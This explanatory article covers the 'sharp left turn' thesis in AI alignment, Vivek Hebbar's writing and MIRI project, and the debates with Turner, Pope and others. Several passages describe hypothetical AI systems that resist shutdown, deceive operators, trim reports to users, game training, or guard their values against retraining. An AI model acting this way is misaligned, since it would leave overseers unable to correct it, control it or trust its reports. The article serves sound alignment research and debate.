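# Vivek Hebbar and the sharp left turn

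## What the sharp left turn claims, and what Hebbar has published on it

The sharp left turn is a predicted turning point in AI development at which an AI's capabilities start to work far outside its training but its alignment does not. An AI is aligned if it pursues what its developers intend, in new situations as well as familiar ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, put the idea forward under this name in June 2022. Vivek Hebbar led a small MIRI team in 2022–23 whose first aim was to characterize the turn. Hebbar now works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, according to the page *Vivek Hebbar* published by MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

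### Soares's argument

Developers train modern AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve its score on some set of tasks. In use, a system encounters situations that its training did not contain, a difference called distribution shift. When skills from training keep working anyway, researchers call it capabilities generalization. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares expects that some team will eventually have a system whose skills generalize so well that it masters physics, bioengineering and psychology, and could threaten the whole world more or less by itself. The team would not need to train it for its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

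Competence in very different fields could arrive together because the fields call for the same habits. Debugging a program and planning a delivery route, for example, both go better if you track evidence and notice when a plan is failing. Soares thinks a simple logical structure underlies these habits, much as a few laws of arithmetic underlie countless facts about sharing out apples. He therefore expects training on almost any demanding mix of tasks to push a system towards the same general competence, which he pictures as a well that systems slide into.

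Nothing similar holds for goals. Bad predictions make a system fail at whatever it is trying to do, so its mistakes show up in its results. But a system can predict well, plan well and achieve its goal even when that goal is the wrong one, and no fact about the world will ever contradict the goal. In Soares's terms, the well has a "free parameter", which is what the system is optimizing for, and no equally strong pull draws that parameter towards what the developers intended.

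The last step concerns constraints that seemed to hold, such as a system's trained acceptance of being switched off. The system may have learned this as a reflex, with no reasons behind it. Once it plans well, it can work out that being switched off would defeat nearly any aim it has, and Soares expects the planning to override the reflex.

Soares illustrates this with a fictional company, OpenMind, which trains its systems in games and simulations. The systems pursue objectives that the operators describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, don't strip-mine in Minecraft, and answer moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment is easy. After the turn, the system keeps one lesson from training. It still doesn't talk itself into believing that bad situations are unlikely, because accurate belief is part of competence. But it is no longer willing to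 be shut down, and it starts to deceive its operators where deception helps.

In the footnotes, Soares clarifies that the turn needs only the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack. It does not require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI rewrites itself into ever more capable versions. Humans cannot do that to their own brains and still far outstrip other animals. Soares would count an AI as "safe" if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so he is not asking for proofs of safety. The difficulty is in aiming a system at anything at all, which he considers harder than deciding where to aim it.

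In two further footnotes, Soares discusses evidence. Soares expects systems to improve on many measures of alignment before the turn, and so gives little weight to a language model that answers moral questions as well as it answers others. A better technical understanding of intelligence could change Soares's mind, as could seeing systems pass certain thresholds of capability without a turn. Soares does not specify these thresholds and hopes only to recognise them on sight. Soares concedes that sceptics may have no reason to change their minds until it is too late, and calls this inconvenient. It is a serious weakness, because a prediction whose early signs look the same as those of its rivals gives researchers very little to test.

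The mechanism also has a gap. Even if no force pulls a system's goals towards the right place, there may be no force pulling them away either, and good goals might stay where training left them. Soares's main support is a comparison with human evolution, which favoured passing on genes and produced people who use contraception. A reader's later review beneath Soares's essay offers an explanation based on gradient descent. Early in training, a network may be a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly serve some goal. A more unified planner would score better, so training moves the network towards one. The planner stores its goals differently from the old collection and may score just as well with different goals, so training doesn't push the network to copy the old ones across. This would fill the gap if networks do change this way, but the reviewer had not worked on the problem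 and offers the explanation as an intuition.

### Taking the claim apart

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (2022), by Vika, Varma and colleagues, who were alignment researchers at DeepMind, divides the thesis into claims that a reader can accept or reject separately. Hebbar did not write this breakdown. The claims are that capabilities generalize to many domains, that alignment techniques that used to work fail during this transition, and that people can neither prevent the transition nor align the system as it happens. Two optional additions to the first claim are that the generalization is sudden and that skills in different domains all generalize at the same time.

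A hypothetical AI office assistant illustrates the differences. Its developers train it to do its work well and to tell its users what it did, what went wrong and what it is unsure of. By the end of training, its reports are full and accurate. Later, the assistant becomes competent enough to redesign how it works. It writes new tools, keeps its own notes and divides large jobs among copies of itself.

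The thesis predicts, first, that the assistant's capabilities will extend to new fields, so that methods it devised for bookkeeping will also work in legal research or chemistry, with no training in either. Vika and colleagues suggest that skills could spread this widely once a system does much of its learning outside the training process, for instance by writing documents to itself, or by finding a general way of learning that replaces its separate tricks for separate subjects. If the assistant's skill stayed patchy and its developers had to train it afresh for each new field, that would count against the thesis.

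Whether this happens abruptly is a separate question. Vika and colleagues describe an overhang, in which many skills improve steadily while one missing ability holds all of them back. For example, the assistant might reason well but lose track of any job longer than an hour. If it then got reliable notes, its performance could jump in dozens of areas at once. Steady improvement from version to version would count against a sudden turn, but it wouldn't show whether alignment keeps up.

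Soares's own case for abruptness is weak. Some people object that a larger organisation would already have a slightly weaker AI that could keep any newcomer in check. Soares replies that humans broke sharply with earlier trends among animals, for example by building machines that fly faster and higher than any bird. The objectors answer that natural selection was a clumsy design process, or that humans were set apart by culture, which will already exist when AI systems arrive. Soares then restates the prediction without arguing further.

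The thesis is mainly about what happens to alignment, which the assistant's reports can illustrate. Full reports take time and sometimes lead a user to halt a job. Training rewarded the assistant for good reports, but several different aims would have produced the same ones. The assistant might want its users to know the truth, or it might want approval, or it might want to finish jobs and treat reporting as a fixed step along the way. Nobody can tell these aims apart by reading the reports while the assistant's methods stay the same. When it redesigns its methods, an assistant that wants informed users will extend its reports to cover the new tools and the copies, whereas one that wants finished jobs will trim whatever slows it down. The thesis predicts that, by default, the assistant will trim. The best evidence against the thesis would be an assistant that goes through several redesigns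 without fresh training in reporting and still tells its users about the new methods when doing so leads them to halt the job. Good reports from before the redesign would not settle the question, and neither would correct answers about whether users deserve to know.

Unlike Soares, other writers expect alignment to generalize farther than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews both sides of the debate and traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much the AI does alone and how much people supervise it. The office assistant example fits this explanation, because people who check every new method before the assistant adopts it can correct its reporting each time, but they have no such chance if it adopts methods unsupervised for months.

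People could still intervene, but Vika and colleagues describe two ways they might fail. They might not notice the transition, because it is too fast or because nobody is paying attention, or they might notice it but be unable to fix the system in time. The first failure is harder to avoid with the assistant, because users would ordinarily rely on its reports to learn that anything had changed. The claim would be weaker if separate activity logs revealed the omissions and the developers could then return to an earlier version and repair the training in a way that survived the next redesign. If the repair failed at that redesign, the failure would support the claim.

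Some of the claims could be true even if others are false. One of the four DeepMind authors later described the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader account of AI risk. The broader account requires far-reaching capabilities, people who fail to intervene, and only a weaker failure of alignment techniques. It does not require a sudden jump. Someone who rejects the sudden turn may therefore still have reason to worry about other routes to disaster.

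### Hebbar's record

As of 9 May 2026, LessWrong, the forum where Soares's essay appeared, listed twenty posts by Hebbar. They date from 26 March 2022 to 13 March 2026, and the latest is about decision theory. None is specifically about the sharp left turn. The most closely related posts are about what training produces and how later training changes it.

| Date | Post | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | *Information Loss --> Basin flatness* | The mathematics of which solutions occupy broad, flat regions among a network's possible settings |
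| 10 July 2022 | *Hessian and Basin volume* | How to measure the size of such regions |
| 10 September 2022 | *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (with others) | How far the final model depends on the order and accidents of training |
| 12 May 2023 | *Infinite-width MLPs as an "ensemble prior"* | Which functions a very wide, simple network favours |
| 11 April 2025 | *How training-gamers might function (and win)* | Models that deliberately do what scores well because they understand that they are in training |
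| 12 May 2025 | *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming* (with others) | An unwanted trait that researchers put into a model in order to study it |
| 12 June 2025 | *When does training a model change its goals?* (with others) | Whether further training alters what a model is after |

Hebbar's comments on other people's posts do not include a direct statement on the thesis either. In September 2025, none of the comments listed on *All of Vivek Hebbar's Comments + Replies*, a page on the Alignment Forum (LessWrong's sister site for technical work), were about it.

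The closest thing to a statement from Hebbar is second-hand. In July 2022 Soares published a follow-up, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, made up largely of imagined dialogues with other researchers. One is headed "Vivek Hebbar, summarized (perhaps poorly)" and draws on an in-person conversation. Soares had said that every part of reality "whispers" to a young AI about how to optimize, while very little of it whispers about what to optimize for. The imagined Hebbar objects that each step of gradient descent carries some information about both. He argues that if the developers can judge well how good an action's consequences are, every adjustment teaches the system about their values as well as about the world, and with the right objective they could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned.

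Soares answers that this assumes all of the system's gains come from training. Soares expects many to come from elsewhere, in the same way that much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. A system could make many such gains without gaining any alignment from them.

Soares warns that the imagined speakers are not the real people, and he showed only a few of the dialogues to the people they depict, so the passage is weak evidence of what Hebbar believed. It does show clearly where the disagreement lies. When the office assistant improves through its developers' grading, they influence each improvement, but they never grade the methods it works out for itself between rounds of training.

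Even if every gain does come from training, the objection also depends on training on the right objective producing a model that pursues that objective. Hebbar's own words on this point are more cautious than the paraphrase. In an exchange with the researcher Koen Holtman about corrigibility, an AI's property of letting people correct it or shut it down, Hebbar placed the hard part of alignment in the complicated relation between a training procedure and the model it produces. Hebbar called a good utility function on paper, meaning a formal statement of what the AI should value, "neither sufficient nor strictly necessary".

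In another comment, Hebbar replied to a claim about how toddlers learn the meaning of "apple" from so few labelled examples. Hebbar guessed that inductive bias accounts for the vast majority of this ability. In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes training settle on one model among the many that would score equally well. Two such models could be an assistant whose goal is to keep users informed and one whose only goal is to finish jobs.

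## Hebbar's MIRI project to characterize the turn, 2022–2023

Hebbar's team at MIRI began in September 2022 with Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Thomas Kwa. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined from MATS around January 2023, and Jeremy Gillen in May. Soares mentored them loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of six. The main account of the project is *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023), a LessWrong dialogue in which two forum users question Kwa. Barnett, Gillen and Hebbar add their own statements.

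Kwa says the project's first aim was to "characterize the sharp left turn". Barnett says this meant taking existing proposals for aligning AI, asking how each would fail, usually because of the turn, and looking for ways to avoid the failure. The team thought it might eventually write a counterpart to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper that gave researchers a shared vocabulary for models that develop their own goals in training. Soares recalled that Hebbar had first asked him about several attempts to think concretely about the turn. None of the arguments convinced Soares, but they were more concrete than he was used to, and he agreed to give the group occasional attention.

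### The exercises

In October 2022 Hebbar was also recruiting people to work with him and Soares through MATS. Applicants had to answer a set of problems that Hebbar had written, which show how he approached the subject at the time. MIRI expected good answers to be useful research and offered prizes, probably about $5,000 for excellent ones.

In one problem, applicants choose a published alignment proposal and give the AI a specific task. One sample task is to guard a diamond in a room against robbers and drones, using cameras, motion sensors and various weapons. Applicants first describe the training process in as much detail as they can. Then they take two or three arguments from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known list of reasons to expect disaster and work out what each one means for that training process. If an argument seems valid, they spell out what will go wrong when the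 training runs. They also look for loopholes in the argument and for setups in which it fails. For one argument, they suggest a fix. If the fix doesn't work, they say whether similar ideas might, or whether some obstacle rules them all out.

For the office assistant described earlier, an applicant would have to explain which reports the graders read, how they score them, and what the assistant has learned by the end of training, not just say that alignment fails to keep up with capabilities. Perhaps the assistant has learned to list every tool on a fixed menu, and so leaves out the tools it later writes for itself. The developers could prevent this by having it write new tools during training and grading those reports too. The applicant would then need to find another failure or accept that the argument doesn't apply to this setup. Work of this kind can turn a general warning into something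 an experiment could check, though it can't confirm Soares's prediction.

In the other main problem, applicants design an AI that maximizes the amount of diamond in the universe, assuming a computer with unlimited speed and memory. Ideally, they write detailed pseudocode, since a description in words can hide the hardest part of a design. They also list every difficulty they notice, including those they don't solve.

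### What the diamond problem leaves unsolved

The problem is older than Hebbar's exercises. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on a reference site about alignment, defines the goal by counting carbon atoms that have bonds to exactly four other carbon atoms. The value of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state:

U = Σₐ ∫ bₐ(t) dt

Here *a* runs over all carbon atoms, *t* is time measured along each atom's own path, and bₐ(t) is 1 while atom *a* has exactly four carbon neighbours and 0 otherwise.

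This removes any dispute about what people value, and leaves little room for an AI to satisfy the wording of the goal while missing its point. Unlimited computing power also removes the need for shortcuts in prediction or planning. Even so, nobody knew how to write the program, which suggests that the complexity of human values is only part of what makes alignment hard.

One remaining difficulty is called ontology identification. A program with unlimited computing power could try every possible set of physical laws and keep those that best predicted its camera readings. The best theory might describe the world as fields, with nothing in it labelled "carbon atom". Because the goal is defined in terms of carbon atoms, the designer would need a rule for finding them in a theory he or she has never seen. Counting diamonds in the camera image instead wouldn't help, because the program could then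 do best by tampering with the camera.

One applicant proposed simulating every possible AI design and building whichever produced the most diamond. The simulation needs the right laws of physics from the start, but physicists have no complete theory, so the applicant had to begin with a best guess. The scheme therefore relies on the designer to supply the accurate world model that the AI was supposed to discover.

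The computer is also part of the universe it acts on. The AI has to understand that damage to its hardware would stop it from making diamonds, and any successor it builds has to share its goal. Arbital describes an easier version that avoids these issues by placing the computer outside the world. The main remaining difficulty is then probably ontology identification, and that version is also unsolved.

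### Whether a learned goal survives

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thought that fairly ordinary training might be enough to get an AI to make diamond. His essay *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022) doesn't mention Hebbar's exercises, and it changes the problem so that the AI has realistic computing power and only has to make a lot of diamond, not as much as possible.

Turner thinks of values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that activate in certain situations. One shard might make a robot approach any diamond it sees. In Turner's story, a network first learns a concept of diamond from a large body of data and examples of human behaviour. The developers then reward it for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching sapphires, other shiny objects or chairs. They do this before the network understands that it is in training, so it can't yet fake its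 preferences.

The AI then trains on harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. Every success strengthens its tendency to act for the sake of diamonds, and new skills develop around that tendency. Eventually it can reason about itself and realizes that further training might change its values, which would lead it to make fewer diamonds. It therefore tests updates on copies of itself and returns to an earlier version if its values drift. Finally, its shards bargain and settle on one stable set of aims that gives diamonds a lot of weight.

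Turner presents this as a template with open questions. One is what being "near" a diamond would mean to an AI that thinks of itself as a robot if it discovered that it runs on a server farm. A commenter pointed out that the story relies heavily on path dependence, because the diamond shard has to form first and then shape everything learned later.

Soares replied on 13 October 2022, arguing that rewarding a robot for reaching diamonds wouldn't teach it to think. Developers would have to add tasks that require thinking, and these would also strengthen other aims, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Any interest in diamonds would probably come mixed with interests in glitter, cut stones and being close to diamonds.

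Soares's most important objection is about what happens when the AI reflects on its conflicting values. Many people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one by one could still drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care about distant people as much as those nearby, or might decide that they had been too attached to the people in front of them. Soares doubts that the strength of a feeling before this kind of reflection predicts whether it will survive.

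Turner answered that other values do no harm if the AI still makes plenty of diamond. He shared the worry about glitter and similar substitutes, but expected relatively simple training methods to deal with them. When it reflects on its values, an AI that chooses plans mainly by how many diamonds they produce has a straightforward reason to reject any new values that would lead to fewer diamonds.

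This exchange helps with a gap in Soares's original argument, which left open the possibility that good goals would stay where training left them. Soares now says the AI's own attempt to make its values consistent could change those goals, while Turner gives a reason the AI might protect them. But Turner's argument only works if the AI already cares mainly about real diamonds when it starts revising its values. An AI that cared mainly about glitter would have the same reason to protect glitter. Another commenter suggested that the values most closely tied to planning, such as seeking power or doing science, would have an advantage when the revision starts. Neither Soares nor Turner had experiments that could settle the matter, and Turner agreed that it needed more serious work, perhaps including a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

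### Distrusting one's own judgement

Hebbar joined a related discussion with Turner in November 2022. Turner was criticizing designs in which an AI searches for the plan that scores highest with some evaluator. The more plans the AI considers, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because of an evaluator error. If all the plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, the evaluator will overrate the winner by an average of about 2.5 standard deviations with a hundred plans and about 4.9 with a million. A powerful search could lead to a much larger error, because it might find a plan that completely fools the evaluator.

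People face a mild version of this problem. They know they sometimes talk themselves into bad ideas, and they try to improve their judgement. When this came up in the discussion, Hebbar asked, "Improve it with respect to what?"

Hebbar suggested that the agent might be loyal to an ideal standard, U_ideal, which it can't calculate directly and so estimates with a fallible judge, Eval. Suppose the agent uses Eval to assess the plan of searching very widely and doing whatever Eval scores highest. Eval predicts that the search would turn up plans that score well on Eval but badly on U_ideal, so it gives the plan a low score and the agent doesn't carry it out. Eval can also approve its own replacement if the new judge seems closer to U_ideal. Hebbar's example of an ideal standard was coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought more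 carefully. He made the proposal tentatively and asked whether other frameworks made sense.

Wei Dai, who has written on decision theory, found the idea tempting but doubted that it described Dai's own case. Dai had no specification of an ideal utility function, and had read about coherent extrapolated volition in a blog, so must have been doing something else before then. Dai thought people have simpler reasons to distrust their judgement, because they regret choices that once seemed good and see propaganda persuade others. They can improve by looking for patterns in their mistakes, working through conflicts between their intuitions, studying philosophy and talking to carefully chosen people.

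Turner replied in an appendix to a follow-up essay and noted that Hebbar might not have meant to describe how people actually work. Turner sees no need for an ideal standard behind a person's values, because it is "shards all the way down, and all the way up". The same values also guide decisions about what to think about. An agent that cares about diamonds can predict that searching for the most persuasive possible plan would end in self-deception and few diamonds, so it never starts the search.

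Turner's answer works best when the agent has a clear idea of what it wants. If it can predict how many diamonds a plan will produce, that prediction serves much of the purpose that Hebbar gave to U_ideal. Dai's account also covers agents with no clear standard, but two people could follow Dai's methods carefully and still end up with different values. Developers of such an AI would have to worry about both its starting values and how it revises its judgement.

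A commenter on Turner's essay raised a similar concern using Turner's example of a child who has learned to work hard at school. If the child moves to a tropical island and studies alone, those habits may no longer apply. To keep working, the child has to recognize the purpose of the habits and adopt it as a conscious goal. The commenter expects a capable AI to do the same with its shards, and warns that the resulting goal may differ from what its developers thought they had taught it.

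Hebbar raised a more practical concern in his exchange with Koen Holtman. Holtman considered the technical problem of corrigibility mostly solved and cited papers with mathematical proofs. After reading less than half of one paper, Hebbar wrote that it appeared to solve a toy problem. He thought this would still be a big deal, since MIRI had failed to solve that version. But he called Holtman's claim misleading about real systems, which depend on what training produces. Holtman replied that later papers explained how the solution applied to machine learning. He added that people could only speculate about the practical difficulty until an AI with general human-level abilities existed.

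The diamond exercise reflects Hebbar's concern. According to a note dated 18 October 2022, applicants who used deep learning had to specify the network's architecture and the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. They also had to explain why the trained model would generalize as they claimed.

### From the turn to idealized reasoning

The team gradually moved away from its first aim and, according to Barnett, began trying to understand Soares's view of alignment, in which researchers can't see how a proposal will fail until they understand how capable reasoning works. The team ended up studying idealized "consequentialist" reasoning, meaning simplified models of an agent that chooses actions for their outcomes.

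In an example given to Bird Concept and colleagues, Gillen wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. Gillen started with a Bayes net, which represents the world as variables with probabilistic links between them. The agent could replace one part of the net with a more detailed version and leave the rest alone. For instance, a guard could learn exactly how a lock works without changing what "the diamond is in the vault" means.

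Barnett noticed that this agent couldn't plan to gather evidence. To do that, it would need a model of its own future planning, so that it could predict what it would decide after learning more. Each fix led to another problem. The team had arrived at the motivation for two older MIRI topics: how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself, and how it can assign probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved. Gillen found this instructive, but several problems remained and the insights were not new to the field.

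Kwa recalls two recurring obstacles that seem to have defeated several proposals, though Kwa wasn't closely involved in that part of the work. One was making sure that an AI's concepts keep the meanings its developers want. The other was an AI's ability to reflect on itself, which might lead it to rewrite its concepts in a more efficient form or invent a new branch of moral philosophy that changes its priorities. Kwa suspects that abilities like these help make humans good at science. If so, developers couldn't remove them from an AI without making it much less useful.

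The planned write-up of the sharp left turn never appeared. In September 2023, Kwa said in the dialogue that the turn is "not really a well-defined failure mode". Kwa described it as the observation that capabilities sometimes generalize further than alignment under certain conditions, and the claim that practical designs for general AI will very likely meet those conditions. Two such conditions are feedback inside the system and alignment that depends on a shallow overseer. The office assistant would meet the second condition if its honesty depended on a simple filter that checked its reports for missing items.

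Kwa's version is easier to investigate than Soares's because researchers could vary the conditions and see whether alignment fails. But the team didn't say how much internal feedback would be dangerous or how thorough an overseer would have to be. Kwa no longer found Soares's original essay vague, but thought the thesis was less than 80% likely to be basically true.

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the team's output. The team usually dropped a problem after a few days to a few months because it seemed intractable or wasn't quite what they wanted. Gillen had learned a lot but called the project a failure by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Hebbar was more positive and still "somewhat excited" about an unspecified direction he had started in late June 2023. He disagreed with Kwa's view that the team lacked concrete problems. He said the direction was far from a formal definition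 but concrete enough to work on.

Secrecy is one reason the record is incomplete. The team needed Soares's approval to share his ideas, and members found it hard to separate those ideas from their own. Soares also kept most of his detailed models from the team because he thought they might help others make AI more capable. But Kwa doesn't hint at any important unpublished result, and had become less worried about sharing the work because a year of it had produced nothing impressive. The team was also inexperienced: Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than a year and a half of research experience. The team's failure to characterize the turn is therefore only weak evidence that it can't be done.

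### Later work by Soares, Gillen and Barnett

While the project was still running, Soares published *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), which makes a more specific argument. The essay grew out of conversations with researchers at large AI companies and doesn't mention Hebbar's project. Kwa had joined the team partly hoping to learn the ideas that became the essay, so it is better seen as background to the project than as one of its results.

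Soares was responding to the suggestion that developers could simply train an AI not to deceive them. In his view, training can't remove deception separately from general reasoning ability. If misleading the operators would help an AI achieve its aims, that is a fact about its situation, and a good general reasoner is good at finding and using such facts. Training may suppress thoughts that look deceptive, but it can't suppress general methods, such as looking at a problem from a different angle, without making the AI much less capable. The AI may combine those methods to gain the benefits of deception in a way that the training never covered.

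This is another reason for Soares to give little weight to good behaviour before the turn. Developers could solve the problem by giving the AI aims that deception wouldn't serve, or by understanding its thinking well enough to stop it from finding the deceptive route. The argument gives the sharp left turn a clearer mechanism, since learned restraints apply to particular kinds of thought while skills can combine freely. Researchers could test this by training a model to avoid deception when a problem is stated in one form, then checking whether the restraint holds when the model translates the problem into another.

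After the project, Gillen and Barnett wrote *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024). Hebbar is not an author. The report is about AI that could greatly speed up new scientific work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Gillen and Barnett argue that because such work involves many unfamiliar obstacles, the AI must choose its actions largely for the outcomes they produce. They expect it to pursue goals that its developers don't want, with catastrophic results, even if the developers take significant countermeasures.

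One of the two later described an earlier belief that language models were safe because they only simulated text, and that a little extra training wouldn't change this. The co-author now thought the mistake was to assume that the same would hold for a model able to do original research. A commenter objected that such a model would need to be able to pursue goals, but not the same goal in every situation. The co-author replied that goals which change with the situation are unstable. Someone who abandons their work whenever they see ice cream, for example, will notice the problem and try to correct it, and a capable AI would have similar reasons to make its goals consistent. The co-author admitted that the strength of this pressure was unclear. Turner's diamond-making AI makes its values consistent for much the same reason, but Turner expects it to keep valuing diamonds.

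## Whether human evolution is evidence for the turn

People cite human evolution as evidence for two separate parts of Soares's thesis. The first is that capabilities can jump, since chimpanzees are close relatives of humans but only humans build rockets. The second is that selection for one thing can produce minds that want something else. Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in passing on one's genes, including through relatives, yet it produced people who use contraception. The turn requires both parts, because an AI that becomes far more capable is much less dangerous if it still wants what its developers intend, and a weak AI with the wrong goal can do only limited damage.

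Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes imaginary people who care only about genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce and would give up sweets as soon as sweets reduced their fitness. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, but would kill themselves on becoming a net drain on the family. Real people aren't like this, because natural selection can only preserve traits that have already led to more descendants, such as a taste for sugar and a love of children. It is also hard for selection to produce a mind clever enough to pursue fitness directly.

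### Pope's explanation of the human jump

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that the human jump had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Pope was then a PhD student at Oregon State University, according to the AI safety podcast AXRP (2023). He and Turner had also developed the theory of values as shards, described in CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022).

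In most species, each animal learns throughout its life and then dies, taking what it learned with it. Only genes reach the next generation, and they change slowly. Humans escaped this limit through culture, which let each generation keep some of what the last one had learned. Pope estimates how much this mattered by assuming that a brain makes two learning updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

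2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution takes one step per generation. Even if culture keeps only one ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances by about 126,000 brain updates in that time, which Pope rounds to 100,000 times the speed of biological evolution. The comparison assumes that a brain update stores at least as much useful information as a generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably stores more but doesn't measure either. The margin is wide enough that culture would still be over a hundred times faster if it kept only one part in ten million.

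On this account, human brains' ability to learn improved smoothly over a long time, with no sudden jump. The improvement mattered little until people could build on each other's discoveries.

AI developers already keep what their systems learn. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and save the result, whereas evolution in effect deleted the learner after billions of steps of learning. Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope points out that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the last. If the factor were ten, all the earlier models together would have used only about 11% as much as the new one, so recovering all of that computation would give a modest boost.

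Pope also looks at AI research that did use two levels of learning, with an outer process that adjusts how an inner one learns. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times more computing power in the inner process. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner process. To repeat what happened to humans, Pope says, a developer would have to do three things:

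1. Deliberately create an inner learning process whose training objective makes no mention of human values. In the human case this process is the brain's own learning, whose objective makes no mention of genetic fitness.
2. Give the inner process billions of times more optimization power than the outer one.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer process.

Pope compares this to a carmaker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers have nothing to learn from the explosions of its cars, because they would never build cars that way.

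Pope has a separate answer to the point about contraception. He argues that ancestral and modern humans are two training runs of the same design on different data, because brains learn throughout life and a person born today never trained on the savannah. Their different behavior is therefore unsurprising. He rejects the description, sometimes given, of humans as a system that evolution trained on the savannah and then deployed in cities, where it misbehaved. Pope considers the way people form values within a lifetime a better guide to AI than the way evolution shaped the species, though he calls this a very low bar.

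This weakens the usual comparison with distribution shift, in which one trained model encounters new situations, but some reason for concern remains. Evolution produced a reward system that worked in one environment and failed to produce the same result in another, and developers could make a similar mistake if they reuse a training method on new data. Pope would reply that developers can see the new behaviour and change the method.

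### Two ways AI could still take off

Pope accepts that AI progress could become very fast in two scenarios. In the first, AI systems help with AI research, and progress accelerates sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. In the second, they seek out new training data for themselves. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might run and analyse experiments much faster than human scientists.

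He expects both to be less abrupt than the human jump, because neither would suddenly introduce a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. Researchers could also study early versions of both for problems. He also expects the gains to be less general, since an AI would still need data from each new field.

To judge whether alignment would survive the first scenario, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capabilities. One of the techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The advances include better ways to spread training across many chips and to let a model look up stored text. Pope doesn't expect any of the 88 possible pairs to conflict catastrophically, even though the people behind the advances weren't trying to protect alignment, but some pairs would need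 engineering work. The main exception is any technique that depends on a model's internal structure, which a new architecture could change. Pope proposes testing his prediction by choosing pairs at random and measuring how much they interfere. However, his list covers advances that people made and had time to examine.

Pope considers the second scenario riskier. Training a model to act a certain way in certain circumstances mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances, which developers can anticipate. The long-term effects of training models on other models' output are harder to predict, and such feedback loops could lead an AI away from human values.

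### Is it really no evidence at all?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes widely about AI, objected that explaining one event in human history doesn't make the whole history irrelevant. He thinks everyone would find the sharp left turn less plausible if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, so what actually happened must count as some evidence for the turn.

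Soares treats the human jump as evidence of general factors that make any powerful learner jump. Pope replied that this inference works only if the jump was unlikely without those factors. He thinks the cultural bottleneck made the jump almost certain with or without them, in which case it is no evidence for them. Pope also considers Mowshowitz's gradual civilization close to impossible and says it would contradict nearly all his models of how learning systems gain capabilities.

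The strength of the remaining evidence depends on how confident one is in Pope's explanation. Suppose a reader starts out 50% sure that the general factors exist, and thinks they would make a human jump certain. If the reader fully accepts Pope's explanation, the jump leaves them at 50%. If they reject it and think the jump otherwise had a 10% chance, they should move to about 91%. If they think Pope's explanation is 70% likely to be right, they should give the jump a 73% chance without the general factors, and move to about 58%. Pope's title is too strong for anyone who doubts his account of the history, but the analogy is fairly weak evidence even for a reader with substantial doubts.

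Mowshowitz also thought Pope's two scenarios looked a lot like human culture. In his view, AI systems that improve AI training resemble people who work out how to teach other people, and many fast copies of a human-level researcher could speed up progress by orders of magnitude. Pope replied that the resemblance is low in the first scenario and moderate in the second, and that resemblance is a poor measure of risk. He argued that we should work out what caused each outcome and ask whether the same causes would have the same effects in AI. He added that fast progress alone isn't a sharp left turn, which also requires alignment to break.

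On alignment, Mowshowitz objected that a technique's success on today's models is little evidence that it will work on much more capable ones, since the worry is that such techniques will stop working. Pope said he had been making a narrower claim, that AI systems doing AI research wouldn't in itself cause misalignment, though something else still could. This is a fair defence of the essay, but it means the essay weakens the historical support for Soares's main prediction without refuting it.

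### What happened with culture

Another critic argued that nobody understands human culture well enough to draw Pope's conclusion. Many animals pass on more than genes. Their young learn by imitation, and beavers inherit dams. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in certain brain areas respond both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which suggests a large capacity for imitation. If passing on more than genes were enough to cause explosive growth, other species should have shown such growth too.

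The critic suggested that culture may instead have crossed a threshold, like a virus that starts an epidemic once each case causes more than one new case on average. Ideas die out below the threshold but spread and improve without limit just above it, so a small change can have an enormous effect. If AI has a similar threshold, human evolution is evidence for a sudden jump.

Pope replied that animals already pass on as much as their channels can carry. A young chimpanzee gets a head start from its mother, but the head start is about the same in every generation. If genes add an amount *g* of useful information per generation, an animal species has about *gn* + *c* after *n* generations, where *c* is the fixed head start. Human culture adds a further amount *k* per generation, so the total grows as (*g* + *k*)*n*, and *k* can be far larger than *g*. Pope accepts that other conditions may also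 have been necessary, such as living on land and paying close attention to others. But he thinks any explanation would still need the huge amount of learning that was being wasted, and he doesn't think AI training wastes a comparable amount.

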